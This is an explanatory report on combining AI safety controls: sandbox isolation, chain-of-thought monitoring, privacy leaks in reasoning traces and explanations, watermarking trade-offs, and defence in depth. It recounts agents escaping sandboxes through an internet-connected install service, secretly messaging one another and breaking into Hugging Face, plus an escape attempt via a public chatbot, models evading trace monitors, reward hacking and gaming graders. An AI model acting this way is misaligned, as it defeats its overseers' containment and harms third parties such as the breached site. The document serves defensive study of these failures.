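The environment is not fully isolated from outside networks. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers full isolation unfeasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has pointed out that physically disconnecting the data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he doubted the extra security would justify the cost.

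Logging an agent's actions can conflict with isolating it. An agent that can edit its own records could hide what it did, so investigators need a copy outside its reach. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI recommended write-once storage for this purpose. But the copy has to leave the sandbox, and any outgoing connection is another route the company must defend. A connection that accepts only log entries and sends nothing back carries less risk than a general one.

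Isolating a network can delay security updates. A connected computer can install a repair within hours of its release, but staff may have to check the repair and copy it into an isolated network by hand. If that takes two weeks, the isolated machines keep a publicly known flaw for two weeks. An internal store of approved updates shortens the delay, but agents may be able to attack the store. They may also be able to attack the collection of web pages, and OpenAI recommends testing every service that a model could access during training, including its internet cache.

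Isolation also delays research, including safety research. In August, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from the new requirements, and many projects involving GPT-6 Astra were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which reduced the conflict but suggests that the restrictions had interrupted some of that work.

A poor substitute for the internet may even encourage an agent to try to escape. Diario TI reports that in the September incident, the model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried to reach outside search engines and eventually sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring detected this in less than 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as planned, and staff cancelled it about two and a half hours later. A better search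 tool might have prevented the attempt, but a containment system can't depend on every task being solvable.

Isolation can also fail without any effort by the model. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, ran evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the public internet reachable. Testers should therefore check the isolation by trying to reach an outside address before an evaluation begins.

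The remaining conflict is that isolation limits what developers can learn from tests. A stored page doesn't change when somebody buys the last ticket, and a stored copy of a shop's site can't send a confirmation email. An agent might behave well in an isolated test but mishandle a live site, or recognise from out-of-date pages that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. OpenAI could also give a model live access in small steps, starting with read-only access to a few approved sites, and compare its behaviour at each step with its behaviour offline.

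## Reasoning traces, explanations and watermarks: controls that reveal information

Tests in an isolated environment can't fully show how an agent will behave outside it, so developers also examine what the model writes as it works. A reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, may show why an agent took an action. An explanation of a single decision helps the person affected check whether the decision was fair, and a watermark helps readers recognise machine-written text. These controls reduce risk by revealing information, but others may use that information for their own purposes. For example, a trace that helps an investigator understand an agent's mistake may also contain a patient's diagnosis.

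### What a monitor can learn from a trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags suspicious behaviour. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. In earlier experiments, misbehaving models often wrote about it openly in their traces, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Models that followed a prompt injection sometimes wrote that they were transferring money because a website had told them to.

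A monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace can catch misbehaviour that a monitor limited to actions would miss, such as a bank transfer that looks legitimate on its own. This helps with both safety and security, because it works whether the model has gone wrong by itself or been hijacked by an attacker. Traces can also show developers that a test is faulty, for instance when a software bug caused the model to fail.

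Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces contain useful evidence. The first is the design of the Transformer, the type of network used in nearly all leading language models. A Transformer computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and information can't flow from a later layer back to an earlier one. If a calculation is too long for one pass, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it again. For example, if a model could do ten dependent steps in one pass, it would have to write down intermediate results at least nine times to complete a plan with 100 steps.

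The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning from habit, even when they don't need to. Developers can rely less on this habit, so a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety if the task was easy enough to do without written reasoning.

Training a model against a monitor that reads its traces can make those traces less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score its work during training.

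In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the research group Redwood Research reports that OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning traces in some of the training for its recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that the mistake did not damage monitoring.

Researchers have also developed ways to measure whether traces remain useful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses an ordinary language model to score how easy a trace is to follow and how completely it covers the reasoning behind the answer. OpenAI has released some of its tests so other developers can report comparable results. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI concluded that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more capable,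 although it called its two measures imperfect. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### Private data in traces

A personal assistant may need to know a user's age to book a medical appointment, but it shouldn't give that age to a restaurant. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 openly available models could make this distinction, and whether private data appeared in their reasoning traces even when they kept it out of their answers. The models had between eight billion and more than 600 billion parameters.

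The main test used 20 invented people, each with 26 personal details such as name, age and health conditions. For each of eight situations, the model received a person's profile and a question about whether to share one of the details, which made 4,160 cases. Green and colleagues told the models to write placeholders instead of private details in their reasoning. In a second test, agents carried out tasks on simulated shopping, discussion and software-development sites.

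In the main test, the eight models trained to reason rarely followed the instruction to use placeholders. Seven of them used a placeholder in at most 1.1% of their traces, and the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, in 5.4%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one private detail.

These details can reach other people even if the software normally hides the trace. On average, the models accidentally continued their reasoning inside the answer 5.55% of the time, and one did so 26.4% of the time. Green and colleagues also used a prompt injection to extract traces. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one private detail that extracting the model's instructions alone did not.

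They then forced three models to reason for longer, increasing the trace from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of traces with private data rose by 12.35 points. The models became more cautious as they reconsidered their decisions, but repeated the private details as they did so. Two also became less likely to share details the task required.

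The main test may overstate how often private data would appear in ordinary work, because every question was about a particular detail, which encourages the model to recall it. Green and colleagues examined 100 traces with leaks by hand and labelled about three quarters of the leaks as simple repetition of one detail. An assistant that had access to a profile but was not asked about it might mention fewer of its contents.

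*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) later found similar leaks with records about other people instead of the user. Between 3% and 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, had protected information in the trace but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B lowered the share of answers with a leak from 55% to 42%. But with reasoning on, 65% of replies had a leak in the answer, the trace or both, so checking only the answers would wrongly suggest that privacy had improved. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

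### Hiding, redacting or shortening a trace

A provider can reduce this exposure in several ways, and each affects different readers.

| Response | What users lose | What the provider's monitor loses | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the trace from users | The original reasoning | Nothing | The full trace on the provider's servers, and any part that slips into an answer |
| Redact private details | Those details | The same details, if it reads only the redacted version | Details that the redaction software misses |
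| Train the model to write less | Reasoning that the model no longer writes | The same reasoning | Private data in prompts and answers |

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, it hid the original traces and, according to its *o1 system card*, showed ChatGPT users a summary instead. The provider can still monitor the full text, but users can't check whether the summary leaves out an error. Outside researchers also lose access, which can make it harder to measure how much private data the traces contain. Green and colleagues tested only open models partly because many commercial services don't provide original traces.

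Showing traces to everyone could also reduce safety. Users could report problems they noticed, but embarrassing traces could pressure the developer to train the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which could make the traces less useful to the monitor. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation on whether to show them.

Redaction keeps the trace but removes private details. Green and colleagues tested software that replaced each private detail it found with a placeholder before the model wrote its answer. Across the eight reasoning models, the percentage of appropriate details that the models disclosed fell by 8.13 points on average, while the percentage of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by 3.13 points.

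| Model | Change in usefulness (points) | Change in the privacy of answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-70B | −15 | +3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | −13 | +6 |
| s1.1-32B | −3 | +10 |
| QwQ-32B | −2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +5 | 0 |

The privacy score covers only the answers, so it leaves out the main benefit, a trace with fewer private details. The loss of usefulness comes from giving the redacted trace back to the model. A provider that only wants safer logs could let the model answer first and then redact the stored copy. The answer would stay the same, but it could still contain private data.

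Redacted logs may be less useful to an investigator. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, replacing every account number with the same placeholder hides the mistake. Labels such as "account 1" and "account 2" would show that the accounts differ without revealing their numbers. Redaction software also has to work across languages, because most models in the 2026 test reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records into English.

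Training a model to write less reduces the amount of text that can leak, and Green and colleagues suggest that more efficient reasoning could help. In their experiment with trace length, however, answers disclosed more private data when the models reasoned less. Korbak and colleagues say that a penalty on length might also cause a model to skip steps that a monitor needs. A provider can restrict access to a hidden trace or keep the original of a redacted one, but it cannot recover reasoning that the model never wrote.

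For many providers, the best compromise is probably to hide the original trace from outsiders, let an automated monitor read all of it, and then delete it or keep a redacted copy. Investigations that begin weeks later will still have less evidence to work with. The approach also has to fit the provider's promises about storage, since the records customers keep under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can include the model's reasoning.

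### Explanations that reveal training records

Explanations of individual decisions predate reasoning traces. A bank might give a rejected loan applicant scores showing that their income counted heavily against them and their postcode slightly. The applicant can use this to correct an error or challenge an unfair decision. But an attacker may be able to use the same scores to work out whether a person's data was used to train the model (membership inference).

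Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, made the first extensive study of this risk. Some of the explanations they examined measure how much the model's output would change if each attribute changed slightly. Suppose that a simple model gives a loan applicant a probability p of repaying. It calculates p by adding up the applicant's attributes, each multiplied by a weight, and converting the total into a number between 0 and 1 with the standard logistic function. The explanation score for attribute j is then

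weight of attribute j × p × (1 − p).

If the model is 70% confident, p × (1 − p) is 0.21. At 99% confidence it is 0.0099, so every explanation score is about 21 times smaller. High confidence can reveal that a record was in the training data, so unusually small explanation scores can reveal it too. A bank that hid the model's confidence to protect privacy could therefore reveal much of it again by publishing explanations.

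Real models are more complicated, but the position of a record relative to the boundary between categories still affects its explanation. The survey *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reports that two other methods for scoring attributes, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, also leaked information about membership in the training data, though generally less than scores based directly on gradients. A company can therefore reduce the leak by choosing another kind of explanation, but it needs to measure how much information still leaks.

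A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed a decision, such as an extra $4,000 of income. This is often more useful to an applicant than a list of scores, but it also reveals how far their record is from the model's decision boundary, which may expose a training record. With enough of these explanations, an attacker can map the boundary and build a copy of the model.

Companies sometimes explain a complex model by training a simpler one to imitate it. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which membership inference worked better against these imitations, and against models designed to be easy to interpret, than against the complex models. An organisation that publishes a simple model to be open should test that model's privacy separately.

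Later research showed that explanations can reveal more than membership. *DeepLeak* (2026) reviews attacks that used explanations to infer race and gender, reconstruct faces or recover private details that users had entered. Attackers recovered such private details on leading commercial machine-learning services.

*DeepLeak* also describes ways to produce explanations with differential privacy. The noise that protects training records can make an explanation less accurate, which matters if an applicant relies on it to challenge a decision. A bank could instead give a detailed explanation of a decision only to the applicant it affects, and limit how many explanations each account can request. This would make it harder to collect explanations in bulk, but each one would still contain the same information.

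### How a watermark changes word choice

A statistical watermark leaves a pattern in generated text that software can detect but readers normally don't notice. Schools could use it to investigate plagiarism, platforms to trace automated disinformation, and developers to filter watermarked text out of future training data. If a competitor trained a model on many watermarked answers, that model might learn part of the pattern, which would give the original developer evidence of copying.

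A common method, KGW, works as follows:

1. The system uses the previous few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division looks random but is repeatable.
2. It raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, δ, before the model chooses the next one.
3. It repeats this for every token, with a new division each time.
4. A detector later reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens in the text.

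If G is the total probability of the green tokens before the change, a green token with probability p ends up with probability

p × e^δ / (G × e^δ + 1 − G).

The detector compares the number of green tokens, s, with the number it would expect by chance. For a text with T tokens and a green share of γ, it calculates

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

With a γ of 0.25, a 200-token text should contain about 50 green tokens. If it contains 90, z is 6.5, which is extremely unlikely by chance. A 20-token text with nine green tokens has the same proportion, but about 4% of unwatermarked texts of that length would have at least as many. Short messages are therefore much harder to trace reliably than essays.

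### Effects on refusals and truthfulness

The division into lists doesn't depend on what words mean, so it can affect whether a model refuses a request. Suppose a model would begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. If only "Sure" is green and δ is 2, the probability of "Sure" rises from 40% to 83%. If only "Sorry" is green, the probability of a refusal rises from 60% to 92%.

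These effects don't always cancel out. Suppose another model would begin with "Sure" only 1% of the time. With a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, the watermark raises that probability to about 2%, averaged over all possible divisions of the vocabulary. The same calculation applies to a model that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, so a watermark could increase both kinds of error.

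*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) measured such effects in models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. It tested KGW and the Gumbel watermark, which uses a secret key to generate the random numbers that select each token. Averaged over all possible keys, Gumbel keeps each token's original probability. But with one fixed key, the same prompt always produces the same answer.

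Both watermarks lowered truthfulness scores in all four models in the main experiment, and KGW usually lowered them more. A language model graded the answers, so the size of the drop depends partly on that grader. The effects on refusals varied much more.

| Model | Change in over-refusal | Change in unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Up 14.2% with KGW and 43.5% with Gumbel | Fell |
| Qwen2-7B | Down 7.0% with KGW and 9.1% with Gumbel | Up 1.2% with KGW and 3.9% with Gumbel |
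| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Little change | Rose |

Phi-3-Mini appeared safer because it refused more requests of every kind. A test that used only harmful requests would have counted this as an improvement. Qwen2-7B showed the opposite trade-off, becoming more helpful with harmless requests but also giving more unsafe answers.

Verma and colleagues ran the main tests at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is. Products often use about 0.7, so the tests may overstate the damage their users would see, though the damage was noticeable above 0.6. Using a larger model didn't reliably reduce it. In one family, the larger versions were less sensitive to KGW but more sensitive to Gumbel on safety tests.

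Their repair, Alignment Resampling, generates several watermarked answers and uses a separate model to choose the best. For Gumbel, they first had to add some randomness so that the answers would differ, which means it no longer exactly preserves the original probabilities. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the average score changes relative to the unwatermarked model by at least

C × √(log n) − ε,

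where n is the number of answers, ε is the damage from the watermark and C is a constant. The first term grows slowly. Going from two answers to four increases it by about 41%, and doubling it takes 16 answers.

Choosing the best of two answers recovered most of the lost performance, and with four, the watermarked models were at least as truthful as the unwatermarked ones. Unsafe answers and over-refusals also fell. But the unwatermarked models got only one attempt, and choosing the best of four would probably improve them too. Extra computation can therefore compensate for the watermark, but the watermark may still reduce performance when both kinds of model get the same number of attempts.

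The repair hardly affected detection. For Llama with KGW, the detector missed 6.5% of watermarked texts before the repair and 6.4% after. With Gumbel, the share missed rose from 2.5% to 3.3%. Across the three models tested, however, the detectors wrongly flagged 4.4% to 10.1% of texts without a watermark. At those rates, a school that checked 1,000 student-written essays would wrongly flag 44 to 101 of them as AI-generated. With a stricter threshold, the detectors would wrongly flag fewer texts but miss more watermarked ones.

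### When provenance names a creator

A watermark that shows only that a machine wrote a text reveals little about the person who requested it. Some watermarks carry more information, and one with 32 bits could distinguish about 4.3 billion accounts. This would help a provider trace a fraudulent message to the account that produced it, but it could also let the provider identify the author of an anonymous political leaflet.

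Provenance metadata raises the same privacy question more directly, because this record attached to a file can include the creator's name, along with the tool used, the time of creation and later edits. A digital signature can show whether somebody has altered the record. A news photographer may want to be named in the record to prove authorship, but being identified may endanger someone who documents police violence.

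The risk also falls more heavily on honest users. They may not know that a file contains metadata, while someone who wants to deceive people can often remove it, for instance by taking a screenshot. Missing metadata therefore doesn't show that a person, rather than an AI, made the file. Requiring metadata to name the creator could expose careful creators without identifying many dishonest ones.

Tools can reduce this risk by recording that AI made or edited a file without naming the user, and by adding a name only if the user separately agrees. A provider could also attach a random identifier to the file and keep the matching account details itself. This hides the user's name from ordinary readers, but the provider's records then carry the same risks as stored conversations.

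## Combining controls and testing them as a set

Every control misses something, so companies usually combine several, which engineers call defence in depth. An attack that gets past one layer should run into another, but how much the second helps depends on whether the two fail for different reasons.

Suppose that a filter misses 10% of attacks and a monitor behind it also misses 10%. If the monitor's failures have nothing to do with the filter's, the share of attacks that gets past both is

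0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

But the same team may have trained both on the same examples, so an attack written in a language missing from those examples could fool both. Suppose that half of each layer's misses have such a shared cause. Then 5% of attacks get past both layers for that reason alone. Each layer misses a further share q of the other 95%, where

0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10,

so q is about 5.26%. The share that gets past both is now

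0.05 + 0.95 × q² = 5.3%.

Adding a third layer with the same weakness would lower the miss rate only to 5.0%, whereas three independent layers would miss 0.1% of attacks. Replacing the monitor with a less accurate control that has different weaknesses would work better. If the new control missed 20% of attacks independently of the filter, the pair would miss 2%.

The difference matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of getting through, compared with 13 attempts if the chance is 5.3%.

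Testing the filter and the monitor separately can't reveal a shared weakness, because each misses 10% of attacks whether or not they miss the same ones. A tester has to run the monitor on the attacks that get past the filter, which would be about 100 out of 1,000. The monitor should miss about 10 of those if the two layers fail independently, but about 53 if half of each layer's failures have a shared cause.

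### The Hugging Face incident

Controls can also share a weakness because they rely on the same equipment. This happened in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two restrictions that should have contained the agents. Many of their sandboxes had no internet access, and agents working on separate tasks had no permitted way to communicate. But OpenAI let the sandboxes use an internal service for installing software, and this service was connected to the internet. The agents learned to use it to leave messages for one another and reach outside sites, which defeated both restrictions.

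The first message appeared during a training run on May 12, and the first unintended internet access came two weeks later. In early July, the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. Security staff closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. By July 8, agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face a few days later, and on July 20 OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

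An internal OpenAI team had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders of the July repair did not know about the message board or understand its significance. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool also raised an alert on June 27, but the evaluation continued. A monitor protects a system only if somebody acts on its warnings. If it detects 90% of attacks but staff respond in time to only half of its alerts, they stop 45% of attacks.

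A company can't treat training and the sandbox as independent layers, because training that fails to make a model behave well may also teach it to break out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their environment when their tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards after doing so, which may have made the final model more likely to attack its sandbox.

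The evaluation gave agents little reason to stop. Each task required them to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret answer, but no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Fewer agents might have looked for a way out if there had been an accepted method for reporting that a task seemed impossible.

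A measure against cheating may have prolonged the attack. Most of the agents had already obtained the secret answer by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would also check whether they had exploited the intended flaw. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, so the extra effort could not improve their scores.

### OpenAI's four layers

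After the incident, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rely on sandboxing alone. In November, it described a defence in depth with four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. The table compares each layer's purpose with its condition during the July evaluations.

| Layer | Purpose | Condition in July |
|---|---|---|
| Model alignment | Make the model unwilling to exceed its task | Earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment |
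| Sandboxing | Limit what the agent can reach | The software service gave agents a way out |
| Blocking safeguards | Stop harmful requests and actions | OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure what the models could do |
| Monitoring | Detect misbehaviour so that staff can intervene | Monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running |

In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI organised its plan to prevent a repeat around four layers: security and containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. If four layers each missed 10% of attacks and failed independently, together they would miss one in 10,000. That calculation would have been badly wrong in July, when all four layers had gaps. Two of the gaps were not independent, because both arose from OpenAI applying fewer protections to internal tests than to its public products.

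The monitoring layer now has several stages of its own, which Diario TI describes:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning trace and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to reconstruct what happened.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the history with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

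The stages use different kinds of evidence, which should reduce shared failures. For example, a misleading reasoning trace could fool both the second and third stages, but it wouldn't change the network logs. The later stages would otherwise never see an attack that the probes missed, so OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the unflagged traffic.

If the probes missed a new kind of misbehaviour 60 times, the chance that the sample would include at least one case is

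1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%.

A single serious event has only a 5% chance of being sampled. The sample is therefore useful for finding what the probes tend to miss, but offers little protection against a rare attack. It also helps only if the second stage recognises behaviour that the first stage missed.

### The replay test

OpenAI's own account of the monitoring system, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026), covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. In one test, the company replayed the agents' activity from July with the new monitors running. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

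OpenAI ran this test itself, after the attack, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI already knew how the attack had unfolded, and in August it had used that knowledge to improve the monitor that searched its records for similar behaviour. If the October monitors benefited from the same work, the replay would overstate how well they would detect an unfamiliar attack.

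A recording also can't show how the agents would have reacted if staff had begun closing their routes to the internet. The press reports of the test don't give the number of false alerts the same settings would produce in ordinary work. If a system sent staff hundreds of false alerts a day, it might raise the right one within 30 minutes, but staff might not read it for hours.

The September escape is better evidence of how quickly staff respond. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it, but cancelling the run took hours. At that speed, staff would still have had more than a day to spare in July. In August, OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. An agent that can do serious damage in ten minutes would require a barrier that does not depend on an alert.

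### Predicting conflicts between defences

OpenAI's layers mostly act at different points, so adding one doesn't usually alter another. Training defences are harder to combine because they all change the same weights. *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2023) examines defences combined with methods for proving who owns a model or its training data.

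One way to prove ownership of a classifier is to train it on a few unusual images with deliberately wrong labels. If a suspected copy gives those images the same wrong labels, it probably came from the original. The method relies on the model learning these images, and differential privacy makes that difficult by limiting each training record's influence. Adversarial training can also interfere, because it changes how the model responds to unusual images.

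Szyller and Asokan found conflicts in several pairs of defences. Weakening either method's settings didn't produce a good compromise. They then changed the ownership methods to avoid relying on the properties that the other defence altered. This avoided the conflict with differential privacy but not the one with adversarial training.

Testing every combination quickly becomes too much work. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) therefore proposes DefCon, a method for predicting conflicts between defences. DefCon considers whether each defence changes the data before training, acts during training, or acts on the finished model. It then checks whether one defence relies on something that the other prevents. For example, the ownership labels rely on the model learning odd records. It also checks whether a later defence could overwrite an earlier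 one's changes.

The method requires no training runs and no changes to the defences. Duddu and colleagues report 90% accuracy on eight combinations from earlier research and 81% on 30 combinations that nobody had studied. The 81% figure is more informative because the team couldn't have built the method around known results.

An accuracy of 81% is useful for deciding what to test first, but it's too low to replace the tests. A system with five defences has ten pairs. If the errors were independent, the chance that DefCon would get all ten right would be

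0.81¹⁰ = 12%.

Its evidence also comes from classifiers, and it predicts whether defences will still work when combined. A pair of defences could pass that test and still increase a risk that neither was meant to reduce.

### Guidance for developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, recommends testing controls individually and together. Individual tests make it easier to find the part that needs repair. Combined tests can reveal vulnerabilities in a system whose parts all work correctly alone, such as OpenAI's sandboxes and software service.

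The Forum's guidance mainly concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Its discussion of trade-offs concentrates on lost usefulness. For instance, removing biology from the training data could make a model harder to misuse but also prevent it from helping to develop vaccines. A company that followed only this advice could overlook an increase in privacy or fairness risk. The Forum also suggests that a better-aligned model might need fewer access restrictions. Relaxing restrictions would be safe only for risks that alignment reduces, and only if the company has tested the alignment against people trying to undo it. The Forum warns that a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes remove a model's alignment.

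*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 controls from 13 documents published by governments, standards bodies and researchers. It sorted 815 of them into 23 groups under four headings (governance, technical measures, operations and transparency), and the other 16 didn't fit any group.

The catalogue gives a company a long list of options but little help in combining them. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link controls to risks, two do so only through their wording, and four don't link them at all. The catalogue's earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), reports that many of the controls did not specify what kind of risk they were meant to address. The Initiative suggests studying how the actions of companies, regulators and other groups reinforce, replace or undermine one another. The 831 controls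 form 344,865 possible pairs, so researchers would have to choose which interactions to study.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024), one of the 13 documents, reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures. The most popular were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would be effective in all the risk areas covered, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination. The survey collected opinions and didn't measure how much any combination reduced a risk. A popular measure such as an audit may also work mainly by leading a company to improve its other controls.

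The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists qualities that make a system trustworthy, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. It warns that treating them one by one will not ensure trustworthiness, because they can conflict. When data is scarce, for example, protecting privacy may make a system less accurate, which can affect fairness. NIST does not rank these qualities in general, but asks organisations to choose between them openly and justify their choices in context. To do this, organisations need to know how large the trade-offs are.

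### A test procedure

A developer can measure the trade-offs as follows:

1. List the risks and decide how large an increase in each would be acceptable. Do this before seeing any results, so that nobody chooses a limit to suit a favoured control.
2. Measure every risk without the new control, repeating the tests to find out how much the scores vary by chance.
3. Apply one control and repeat all the measurements.
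4. Ask skilled attackers who know how the control works to try to get round it.
5. Test the control together with the others and, where possible, in a different order.
6. Redesign or reject the combination if any risk exceeds its limit, and repeat the tests after a major update.

The fourth step matters because weak tests can miss a conflict. Direct questions, for example, did not reveal the leak of email addresses after Safe Unlearning. Attackers should therefore try several methods, including some the control's designers did not use.

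A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how a test would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so a test can help compare two versions even if its failure rates are wrong. But if a new control makes tests easier to recognise, the comparison may also mislead, so OpenAI combines fixed tests with observations of real use and attempts by AI agents to provoke misbehaviour.

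For the fifth step, a tester needs to distinguish overlap from conflict. Let R₀ be the success rate of attacks with neither control, R₁ and R₂ the rates with each control alone, and R₁₂ the rate with both. If each control stops the same proportion of attacks whether or not the other is present, the combined rate should be

R₁₂ = R₁ × R₂/R₀.

Suppose that 40% of attacks succeed with no controls, 10% with only the first and 20% with only the second. The formula predicts 5% for the pair. If 8% succeeded against the pair, the controls would partly overlap, but together they would still be better than either one alone. If 12% succeeded, the controls would conflict, because adding the second would have undone some of the first one's protection.

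The order of controls matters for software outside the model as well as for training defences. A monitor that reads an agent's records before the company redacts them gets more evidence of misuse than one that reads them afterwards, but also more private data.

### A bank's coding agent

Suppose that a bank wants to give its programmers an AI agent that reads code and bug reports, runs programs and proposes changes. The bank starts with an open-weight model and plans five controls:

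- It trains the model on its own code and support messages with differential privacy.
- A filter blocks requests for help with hacking.
- A misuse monitor compares sessions over 30 days, using logs in the bank's own storage.
- A sandbox limits the agent's files and network connections.
- A second monitor reads the agent's reasoning traces, which the bank also stores.

The table shows what the bank expects before testing. "Unknown" means that the bank can't predict the direction with much confidence, including cases where two effects might cancel out.

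| Control | Prompt injection | Agent's own mistakes | Misuse by staff or thieves | Leaks of customer data | Worse service for some staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | Unknown: protection for training records may not affect responses to hidden instructions | Harms: lower accuracy could mean more faulty code | Unknown: one privately trained model refused fewer harmful requests | Helps: the model memorises less about each record | Harms: accuracy may fall most for teams with little training data |
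| Hacking filter | Helps: it can catch some hidden attack instructions | Unknown: it may stop a dangerous command or leave a repair half done | Helps: it blocks some attack requests | Unknown: the effect depends on whether the filter stores flagged text | Harms: it blocks security staff more often |
| Misuse monitor | Helps: it can link similar attacks across sessions | Unknown: rules for misuse may not detect mistakes | Helps: it can reveal a slow campaign | Harms: the bank now stores 30 days of sensitive sessions | Unknown: some teams may receive more false alerts |
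| Sandbox | Helps: a hijacked agent can reach less | Helps: a mistaken command can damage less | Helps: a stolen account gives access to fewer systems | Helps: the agent can't send data to unapproved addresses | Unknown: teams with unusual tools may face more restrictions |
| Trace monitor | Helps: a trace may mention the hidden instruction | Helps: it may reveal a bad plan before the agent acts | Unknown: the trace may not show what the user intends | Harms: stored traces can repeat customer data | Unknown: the monitor may work less well for some languages |

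Four controls should help against prompt injection, but three of them depend on recognising harmful text or behaviour. A well-disguised instruction might get past the filter and both monitors. The sandbox doesn't need to recognise the instruction, so the bank should prioritise testing the sandbox on attacks that get past the other three.

The last column has no "helps". All five controls could look successful in security tests while making the agent worse for particular teams. To find out, the bank would have to measure errors, blocked requests and false alerts for each team, and give staff a quick way to challenge a block.

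Switching each of the five controls on or off gives 32 possible combinations. The bank could begin with 12: none of the controls, each one alone, all five, and the full set with each control removed in turn. The last group shows whether each control still adds anything when the others are present. Measuring all five risks for each combination would take 60 measurements instead of 160. This smaller set would miss some interactions, so the bank should also test pairs that seem likely to conflict.

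Suppose the bank tests for leaks by planting fake customer records and asking staff with ordinary accounts to try to obtain them. They succeed in 20 of 1,000 attempts without the trace monitor and in 32 of 1,000 with it. The rise is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 2.6 points, so the sample is too small to rule out chance.

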